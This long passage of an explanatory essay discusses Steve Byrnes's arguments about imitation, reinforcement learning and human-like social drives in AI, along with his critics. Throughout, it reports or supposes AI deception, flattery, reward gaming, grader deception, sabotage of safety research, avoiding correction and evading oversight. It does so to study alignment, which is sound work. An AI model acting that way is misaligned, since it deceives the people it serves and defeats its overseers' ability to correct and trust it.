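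People seem to be a counterexample, since they pursue goals, built a civilisation and mostly aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees and credits the social instincts that evolution gave them. He thinks there is probably a way to give an AI something similar, but that nobody has found it.

Byrnes argues that people imitate because they want to, so the fact that children learn much of their conduct from their parents doesn't show that imitation itself produces good agents. Predicting what someone will say involves sounds, while speaking requires commands to the throat muscles, and the brain has no mechanical way to turn one into the other. A person who saw someone else find an apple in a cupboard takes one from there because she already wanted an apple. A teenager takes up skateboarding because he admires the skateboarders. In both cases a desire leads to the copying, whereas a language model in pre-training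 needs no desire to copy.

This fits the children who kept copying useless steps, if they did so partly to belong. One commenter objected that children absorb some things without wanting to, such as grammar or the fact that hidden objects still exist. Byrnes cited a study in which chicks that had never met another animal behaved as if they knew that hidden objects still exist. He added that honesty is different in any case, because in every culture the idea of lying has occurred to someone.

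Other readers of Byrnes's argument questioned whether there are only two options. One suggested that a model could think for a long time, keep its best and kindest answers, and train on those. Byrnes replied that the model would also train on its mistakes and become more confident in them. Another reader expected reinforcement learning on top of imitation to produce agents that pursue goals the way good scientists or entrepreneurs do, within moral limits they had already acquired.

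The mixed case, in which an AI has goals about outcomes and also has other scruples, is the most important one. The discussion of *Foom & Doom 2* covers an argument that this mix wouldn't last. Suppose an AI shop assistant wants customers to pay the right amount and also refuses to lie. It may notice that one lie would prevent ten overcharges. If it puts outcomes first in every such conflict, reflection will gradually remove its other scruples. But people face these conflicts all the time, and many keep their scruples. Whether an AI would do so depends on how it judges its own values, and it can't simply be assumed to judge them by outcomes alone.

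### Whether a system can learn to learn by imitation

The first half of the dilemma depends on the claim that imitators can't make discoveries as people do. Byrnes's explanation concerns continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems lack this ability. For example, someone can explain a subject to a language model in one conversation and find that it has retained nothing in the next.

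Byrnes uses the example of Joe, who spends a month studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. A language model can imitate Joe before or after that month, but Byrnes claims that it can't imitate how Joe changes during it. A model trained on the diaries of a thousand people learning category theory would learn the theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not the general process of making sense of something new, so it couldn't use that process to invent a field.

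He proposes a demanding test in which millions of language models are put in a sealed box with a virtual world and run for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they make the kind of progress humanity has made since 30,000 BC. Humanity made that progress with no outside source of training data.

A technical argument supports the claim. Suppose a network is trained to imitate a game-playing program as it improves over a million steps of reinforcement learning, and developers then freeze the network's weights. To keep imitating the program, the network would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, the effects of millions of changes to the program's weights. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but his claim is about practical systems. One reader argued that the obstacle is the design of today's language models rather than imitation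 itself.

A large language model passes each new word through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning can build on one another before it writes the next word, but it can get around this limit by writing notes to itself. Byrnes replies that a note about eigenvectors is gibberish to a reader who has no concept of a matrix, and that a frozen model reads its notes as a newcomer every time. His critics expect that models could learn to write explanations they can quickly absorb. One critic also reported training a small recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, to imitate a program that learns which of several gambling machines pays best. The training examples lasted 50 steps, but the frozen network apparently kept learning up to step 100. This informal test used a very simple problem, but it suggests that imitating a learning process isn't impossible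 in principle for small, practical networks.

A system that does change its weights as it learns needs a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that keeping whatever seems right would let errors accumulate, so the system needs an objective standard of success. In the long run, that standard would shape its conduct, rather than human text. For example, if each cycle of learning added material equal to a tenth of everything the system had trained on so far, pre-training text would make up about half of the total after seven cycles, 9% after 25 and less than 1% after 50.

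A commenter suggested continuing to train the system's character throughout. If character training made up a tenth of each cycle's material, its share of the total would approach 10% and stay there. Brennan and colleagues' results with small networks give this idea some support, since networks that replayed old experience kept their habits much better than those that didn't.

Byrnes doubts that it would work for long. Training a model on the statement that it is honest helps because honest behaviour usually follows such statements in human text. If everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" had then lied, the same training would make the model lie. As a model drifts further from human text, there is less reason to expect its conduct to match its words. Developers could instead have a fixed judge reward good conduct, but a strong learner might find ways to fool the judge. These points are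 reasons for doubt but don't prove that it would fail, because a system could also keep learning what its words mean from continued contact with people, though the sealed box rules out such contact.

### What reinforcement learning and mathematics show so far

Byrnes believes that language models owe their abilities almost entirely to pre-training, and cites three papers from 2025 that play down the contribution of reinforcement learning. A reader objected that reinforcement learning's share of training keeps growing, so those papers may not stay relevant for long. Another reader asked whether Byrnes would change his mind if systems stayed mild even once reinforcement learning dominated their training. Byrnes answered that dominance should be judged by whether reinforcement learning has made the effects of pre-training irrelevant, not by the amount of computing power used.

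He named three developments that might confuse him. He would definitely be confused by a mild-mannered system trained by reinforcement learning from random starting weights, with no pre-training. He would probably be confused by one that still behaved well after its written reasoning had become unreadable in any language. He would perhaps be confused by a model that achieves results its pre-trained version would reach about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, however cleverly anyone sampled from it.

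The third criterion is hard to apply to long projects. If a project takes 100 steps and the pre-trained model gets each right 10% of the time, it will complete the project once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts on average, even though it is capable of every step. If reinforcement learning raised the rate to 99% per step, the model would complete the project 37% of the time. Byrnes's condition about clever sampling would exclude this case if something could check each step, because the pre-trained model could retry each one until it succeeded. For steps that nobody can check, it is unclear what the criterion would show.

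Language models have recently had notable successes in mathematics, where a computer can often check the steps. When a critic cited one system that seemed to progress like human mathematicians, Byrnes pointed out that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. People did mathematics for a long time without such programs.

A proof checker like Lean provides a standard of success that doesn't come from imitation. Results obtained with such checkers show that language models can go beyond the proofs people have written, but they also support Byrnes's view that this requires something besides imitation. The results provide little evidence about ruthlessness. Flattery and threats have no effect on a proof checker, so a system rewarded only for valid proofs has few opportunities to gain by mistreating people.

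Byrnes also had the impression that mathematicians hadn't seen models introduce useful new concepts, though such impressions can quickly become outdated. As a better test, he suggests removing linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a model's training text, giving the model textbooks on the subject to read, and asking it to solve problems that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail, though by his account nobody had tried the test.

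The evidence about conduct is mixed. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks tried to sabotage safety research, and many of the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 evaluation tried to deceive the grading system, although others refused or held back. But Marks and colleagues had the impression that an assistant's character predicted its behaviour no worse in 2025 than before, even as post-training grew. One would expect mixed evidence from systems that combine imitation with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show what happens when reinforcement learning dominates. Researchers could test this by giving copies of one pre-trained model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning on the same tasks and recording how often each copy breaks a rule when it seems safe to do so. Byrnes's view would gain support if the rate kept rising, and his critics' view would if it levelled off at a low rate.

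### Characters for a superintelligence

Some developers hope to carry a good character from today's assistants into much more capable ones. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the persona selection model is roughly true but argues that the plan would fail anyway, because pre-training text contains no real superintelligence to copy. A kind character knows not to kick a baby out of the way to reach the coffee machine. But a superintelligence would understand its choices through concepts that no writer ever had, and the text doesn't show what a kind person would think about those concepts.

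People's values might also grow with their understanding, but by a different process. The post's author doubts that rewarding a model for solving programming and maths problems would give it the values people would reach by growing and reflecting as they choose. The author compares this to two people shooting at a wall in the dark, one with a paintball and the other with an arrow, which will probably miss the paint.

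One reader pointed out that people who enhanced their own intelligence wouldn't have a kind superintelligence to copy either, so the same worry applies to many other plans. Another expected no sudden break, because the traits that training had strengthened would mostly persist as the model improved. The danger then would be a character that only pretended to be good, or one that had suppressed its resentment until it was powerful enough to show it. Developers might be able to detect such a character early, unlike a problem that appears only at the end.

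A third reader would avoid the leap by building AI safety researchers of roughly human ability and leaving the rest of the problem to them. Pre-training text does cover characters at that level. The plan resembles Christiano's programme, with AI researchers in place of the tree of copies. It works only if those researchers solve the problem before someone builds a superintelligence without them, or persuade people to wait. The post's author is confident that a model whose doubts led it to refuse such work would simply be retrained.

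### Whether people are the right thing to copy

Byrnes and his critics mostly agree that copying people makes a system milder. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues questioned this in their 2025 proposal for "Scientist AI". People want to stay alive, and they deceive one another when it suits them. A system that imitates them can acquire both tendencies, and if it is more capable than people, it could be much better at acting on them. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend against building powerful agents that imitate or please people.

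Scientist AI, the proposed alternative, would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals. If a cashier writes that she returned the money, an imitator learns to write such sentences. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why she wrote it. She may have returned the money, or she may have kept it and be afraid of losing her job. Scientist AI would still need to understand self-preservation and deceit to predict people, but it wouldn't need to protect itself or deceive anyone.

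Cohen and Hutter could reply that human self-preservation and deceit have never led anyone to exterminate humanity, so an AI that copies these traits faithfully shouldn't do so either. That reply addresses only extinction, and it assumes the copy is faithful. Leaving out human examples wouldn't remove all the danger, since an agent trained to reach goals may learn to avoid being switched off without having seen anyone fear death. People's writing also contains a great deal of honesty and restraint, which a system that learned nothing from human conduct would have to acquire another way.

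A system that only answers questions can still become part of an agent. Someone could ask it which of a thousand possible actions would bring in the most money, take that action, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues propose a more cautious use, in which Scientist AI estimates the probability that another system's planned action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. An AI shop assistant could then keep the manners it learned by imitating people, while a separate system that does not imitate people decided whether to allow each transaction.

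## Proposals to copy human social drives instead of human behaviour

Unlike Bengio and colleagues, who would keep human drives out of AI, Byrnes would put some of them in. In his proposal, programmers would give an AI something like the drives that make people want to help others, fit in and learn from those they admire. The AI would then learn how to behave from the people around it, as children do. The programmers wouldn't train it to imitate people, although it might watch many videos of them to learn about their feelings.

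These proposals are theoretical, because the systems they concern do not yet exist. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) assumes that someone has worked out how the brain produces intelligence and has built a "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence) that learns throughout its life by reinforcement learning. In his scenario, the AGI is ruthless, and its programmers ask Byrnes what reward function to write instead. He has no finished answer. He says he hates his favourite plan and expects it to fail, but likes the others even less. Research offers little help so far, and Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the choice of training signals as deeply underexplored compared with network designs and learning rules.

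### Four social rewards

Byrnes thinks of the brain as a reinforcement learner whose reward function evolved. Pain counts as negative reward, and eating when hungry as positive. Desires are learned, because a thought that comes just before a reward becomes attractive in itself. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he proposes that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem gives a person, here called Anna, four kinds of reward from another person, Ben:

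| | Ben isn't thinking about Anna | Ben is thinking about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Ben feels like a friend | Sympathy Reward: she enjoys his pleasure and dislikes his suffering | Approval Reward: she enjoys being well thought of |
| Ben feels like an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: she enjoys his suffering | Provocation Reward: she enjoys annoying him |

Byrnes gives no formula, but a rough version of his account would be

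$$r = f \times a \times e$$

Here $e$ is the pleasure or displeasure that Anna thinks Ben feels, $a$ is how important he seems to her, and $f$ is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. If $a$ is 2 and Ben's pain is −3, Anna's reward is −6 when he is a friend and +6 when he is an enemy.

Anna doesn't have to see Ben for this to work. Byrnes compares it to the fear of spiders. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people would learn to close their eyes. He thinks they don't because a learned predictor feeds into the reward itself, so believing a spider is nearby is unpleasant too. Anna can therefore suffer over a friend in another country, or enjoy a compliment an hour later, when she understands it.

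Byrnes would probably leave spite out of an AI. It could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But he suspects an AI lacking a major human emotion might be worse at simulating people, so it might need a trace of spite, perhaps only during training.

### Why sympathy alone would be dangerous

An AI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes expects it to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or to replace humanity with matter arranged to feel bliss. Sympathy pushes people in this direction too, giving them some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes counts lobotomies among the historical results of sympathy.

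In people, Approval Reward usually wins this conflict. Anna wants others to think well of her, and gradually she also comes to want to be someone they would think well of. Byrnes traces pride, norm-following and respect for other people's wishes to this reward. His *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) uses it to explain why people don't always pursue power ruthlessly. In the discussion of that essay, he said he had "strong concerns" about whether Approval Reward would work in an AGI, but no proof that it wouldn't.

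Approval may also support sympathy. Anna can end her distress at Ben's pain by helping him or, often more easily, by thinking about something else. Byrnes suggests that people keep paying attention to someone's pain partly because they like to imagine that others admire their compassion.

### How a child takes up an admired hobby

One of Byrnes's examples is a person who is proud of an encyclopaedic knowledge of Disney princesses because the cool older children at school were keen on them. With some invented details, his mechanism works as follows:

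1. Mia, who is seven, admires two older girls. They seem important to her, so their feelings have a large effect on her reward.
2. She mentions a princess and they smile. She can see that they feel good while thinking about her, and this gives her Approval Reward.
3. Her brain gives credit to the thought that came just before the reward, so knowing about princesses begins to feel good.
4. At home she imagines how impressed the girls would be if they could see her learning every character's name. This is rewarding too, so she practises with nobody watching.
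5. Eventually she thinks of herself as an expert. She is ashamed to get a name wrong even in front of her little brother, who wouldn't notice.

A clone of the older girls would repeat what they say, including their mistakes, whereas Mia may watch films they have never seen because she wants the kind of knowledge that impresses them. Girard would call this mimetic desire, although Byrnes traces it to her wish for the girls to think well of her. In Byrnes's account, a desire fades when it stops predicting reward, so Mia may lose interest in princesses if the girls move on to football and nothing else about princesses rewards her.

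Children could come to value honesty in the same way, but a reader of *Social drives 2* (2025) doubted that approval explains why people punish liars. The reader argued that if nobody had ever punished anyone, punishing a liar wouldn't show that one valued honesty, so it would earn no approval. Byrnes replied that ordinary conflicts could lead people to start punishing each other. When two sisters want different dinners, each makes the other's evening worse and they get angry. Everyone then learns that people get angry at things they dislike, so if Mia scorns a classmate who calls princesses babyish, the older girls can tell whose side she is on. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't worked out in detail how a friend starts to feel like an enemy.

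He calls Mia's route to pride "person-first". In the "desire-first" route, a child first loves the films, then comes to admire others who love them, and ends up just as proud.

Byrnes prefers the desire-first route for AI because an AI that seeks a particular person's approval may learn to seem honest instead of being honest. For example, if a supervisor approves of 100 reports, of which 80 are honest and 20 are misleading in ways he misses, the AI is rewarded every time it seems honest, even when it isn't. Byrnes also expects an AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, since people react directly to how it comes across.

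Byrnes would instead make the AI find confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful, in the hope that it would come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He explains his own scruples about honesty this way, and concedes that the plan may appeal to him partly because it is familiar. The weakest part is the step from enjoying understanding to being honest with others, because plenty of people enjoy knowing things and keep them to themselves. Byrnes also describes his own grasp of the mechanism as hazy.

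### Whose feelings would count

Even well-designed social rewards would do harm if the AI applied them to the wrong beings. It might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes thinks that people have innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving. These reliably respond to family members but leave many borderline cases, such as flies. Programmers could build similar detectors for an AI. Byrnes would tune them to people only, and rely on people's wishes to protect animals.

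Detectors don't remove an AI's incentive to ignore human suffering. If that suffering gave the AI negative reward, the AI could improve its reward by treating people as unimportant, as enemies or as machines, or by persuading itself that they were fine. People do all of these things. An AI might also be able to change its own code to avoid the negative reward.

### Whether good conduct needs a chance of being caught

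Byrnes was undecided for a long time about whether Approval Reward would restrain an AI far more powerful than people, and he presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist says that approval keeps people honest because they have similar amounts of power and can catch and shame one another. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would discover, so it would have no reason to imagine being caught. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into giving it.

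The optimist answers that approval also produces pride, which doesn't depend on being caught. People can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they don't try to brainwash the cartoon character. Byrnes also dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind it, and he readily disagrees with people in public when he is sure he is right, even if they will think less of him. So he seems to care more about being honest and correct than about avoiding disapproval.

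Suppose an AI gains 1 unit from a lie and loses 1,000 if it is caught. If this possible loss is its only reason for honesty, it should lie whenever the chance of being caught is below one in 1,000. If lying also hurts its pride by 5 units every time, this lie is never worthwhile. But a large enough gain can outweigh a fixed penalty. A lie that gains 6 units would still be worthwhile if the chance of being caught were low enough.

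The pessimist also suspects that pride lasts only while real people occasionally reinforce it, because people start behaving irrationally or badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for decades and in Byrnes's view stayed sane and humble, and suggests that programmers might find a setting that makes such reinforcement unnecessary. Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the AI acquires them in the right way.

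The evidence for this is thin, consisting of one man's introspection and the examples of a few rulers. A commenter on Byrnes's earlier work thought that fear of punishment and dependence on others explain more of people's good behaviour than social instincts do. Byrnes largely agreed, but said he needs only some people whose kindness doesn't depend on either. Those people also had an upbringing and friends, though, so they don't show that social drives alone are enough.

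### Whether aims would displace virtues

An AI with both rewards would have aims for the future as well as virtues, and the aims might gradually override the virtues. Byrnes's pessimist imagines an AI that wants universal bliss but also respects social norms. It might slowly shift the norms until they allowed what it wanted, without ever breaking one. The optimist replies that an AI with enough foresight to do this would also notice what it was doing, and its virtues would discourage it from continuing.

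A commenter on Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) gives a reason to expect that the virtues would fail to constrain an AI's plans. If the quickest way to work goes through a smelly passage, a person who dislikes the smell can still go that way by wearing a mask. Similarly, an AI that merely found lying unpleasant might mislead people in ways that didn't feel like lying. To prevent this, the AI would have to care about whether it misled anyone, now or in the future, and the commenter expects training to produce a shallower concern.

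The optimist argues that a strong enough Sympathy Reward would make the AI a ruthless maximiser of bliss and a weak enough one would have no effect, so some strength in between should do some good without overwhelming everything else. The pessimist accepts this argument but notes that it isn't conclusive. The AI might switch abruptly from one extreme to the other, or the safe range might move as the AI became more capable. Byrnes also attributes both rewards to the same circuit, so changing that circuit's strength would not by itself change the balance between them.

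### Desires that change too much or too little

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes distinguishes learning facts from learning desires. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda knows more but wants the same things. Someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it has a new desire. In its simplest form, the desire $V$ for an action moves towards the reward $r$ that the action brings, at a learning rate $\eta$:

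$$V \leftarrow V + \eta\,(r - V)$$

Suppose an AI adviser gets a reward of 0.4 for being candid with a client and 1.0 for flattering one. Its desire for candour starts at 0.9 and its desire for flattery at 0.1, with a learning rate of 0.1. If it tries both in every round, its desire for flattery becomes the stronger of the two in the ninth round. This is over-shaping (Byrnes calls it "over-sculpting"), in which the desires fit a flawed reward too well. A more capable AI might force people to give it good ratings.

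Programmers could set the learning rate to zero after five rounds, when candour is still ahead by 0.70 to 0.47. But the result would then depend on the AI's starting values. If flattery had started at 0.9 and candour at 0.1, the programmers would have locked in flattery.

Stopping early also leaves the AI with vague ideas that it must apply to new cases, which Byrnes considers the main danger of under-shaping. For example, the AI might have to decide whether it would be helpful to argue an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. A person can keep consulting her own reactions while thinking this through, but an AI with fixed desires has only the associations it had when the learning stopped. Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because, when they ask whether something counts as human flourishing, they are largely asking whether it seems good to them.

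People seem to stop some kinds of learning selectively. In one of Byrnes's thought experiments, an all-powerful being offers him a series of secret bargains. On the first day, he can protect 100,000 people from HIV by putting a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye. By the tenth, he can get his spouse a bubble tea by destroying a planet of billions of happy aliens. Byrnes would refuse the later bargains, but an AI whose reward depended only on what others could observe would learn that secret harm brings reward, and might accept ever worse ones.

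His explanation was that people learn what compassion responds to when others are physically present, and don't unlearn it when they are absent. In his 2026 notes he corrected the emphasis, writing that stopping the learning can produce phobias and caution but doesn't by itself produce kindness. He thought it mattered more that the reward responds to the right thing, in this case the belief that the aliens are happy.

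An AI might also protect its desires from change, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. This would help if its desires were good, but would make bad ones harder to correct. Byrnes doesn't think such resistance is inevitable, because people sometimes welcome a change in what they want.

He is left with two dilemmas, one about an AI's immediate sense that something is good or bad and the other about its settled values:

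| What might change | If it keeps changing | If it stops changing |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral reactions | In new conditions, such as after new inventions, the training signals reward the wrong things | The AI's picture of the world changes, and its old reactions no longer mean what they did |
| Values, such as the belief that torture is bad | Nobody can predict what the AI will want later | The AI can't grow morally, and its values may break down in a very different world |

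Byrnes thinks an AI's values could drift even without new technology, because careful philosophy alone could severely change its concepts. If he has to choose, he would mostly let the AI's reactions and values keep changing, as people's do, and trust it to protect the values that matter to it. The outcome would then depend on which values the AI has when it starts to reflect. He would delay some of the danger by having the AI advise people about the risks of superintelligence before anyone uses it to transform the world.

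### Whether understanding people brings a wish to help them

Kaj Sotala is more hopeful in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023). He proposes that people have an innate drive to fulfil the preferences of those they care about, and that they already use most of the mental machinery for it for other purposes. Two people carrying a table know without speaking who should take which end, because each simulates what the other wants. If they also value seeing those simulated preferences fulfilled, they have the drive. For example, Sotala doesn't care about dolls, but he is happy when a friend who collects them finds a new one.

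If he is right, making AI more capable might solve much of the alignment problem, because an AI has to simulate people well to follow their instructions. Unlike sympathy, the drive would aim at what a person wants instead of how she feels, so an AI with this drive wouldn't put her on a heroin drip she had refused.

Byrnes objected in the comments that the small addition is the hard part. He argued that an AI that understands people also understands the phrase "not killing everyone", so one could just as well say that it only needs to value that. Sotala replied that simulating preferences has a simpler and more natural description than any particular concept. He hoped the drive would emerge with a fairly small change to the reward, much as language emerged from training on enough text, though he couldn't say what the change would be.

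Byrnes thinks that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, almost certainly represented people's preferences far better than toddlers do, yet toddlers seem to have the social drive. If so, understanding people is not most of what an AI needs to have that drive, and simulating them better would not supply it. A servant who fears his master also simulates what the master wants without caring whether the master is happy.

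Someone would also have to decide which preferences count, for instance when a person is drunk or when the AI could change what the person wants. Sotala acknowledges that people's answers to such questions depend on their culture. He also warns that an AI might attach itself to one person or group and impose their values on everyone else.

### Gaps in the neuroscience

Byrnes's proposal depends on a brain circuit that, to his knowledge, scientists have not yet found. By analogy with the cells that control hunger, he suspects that one group of neurons represents "friend" and another "enemy", and that each inhibits the other. He says that two, three or seven circuits could equally well have produced the behaviour he attributes to one. He also lacks a detailed model of human emotions, which would help programmers identify emotions inside an AI. The theory is still changing, and he now tells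 readers of his earlier essay *Valence & Liking / Admiring* to read his later posts instead.

Other researchers explain norms differently. Westra and Andrews's *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* lists theories based on prediction, reinforcement learning, shared intentions and specialised adaptations. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes that people inherit mechanisms specialised for norms, and offers an account based on cultural evolution. Approval Reward isn't specific to norms, so it could be compatible with Heyes's account, but an AI would then need the right culture as well as the right reward.

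The idea that pride is an evolved motive has some independent support. Researchers featured in a UC Santa Barbara report argue that pride helped our ancestors weigh self-interest against the approval of people whose help they might need. But this also supports Byrnes's pessimist, since a superintelligence might never need anyone's help.

A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay questioned whether innate drives are the best source of morality. The commenter argued that people long tolerated slavery they could see, and that much of what we now value came from culture and explicit reasoning. The commenter would rather be ruled by an AI with the morality of Claude Opus than by a randomly chosen person. Byrnes agreed that imitation makes today's language models basically fine, but he expects later systems to rely on it less. He also argued that moral movements draw on innate feelings such as compassion.

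Byrnes next plans to compare his theory with research on personality, because he thinks people differ partly in how strong their innate drives are. People who crave approval but feel little sympathy would be especially informative, since he attributes both rewards to the same circuit.
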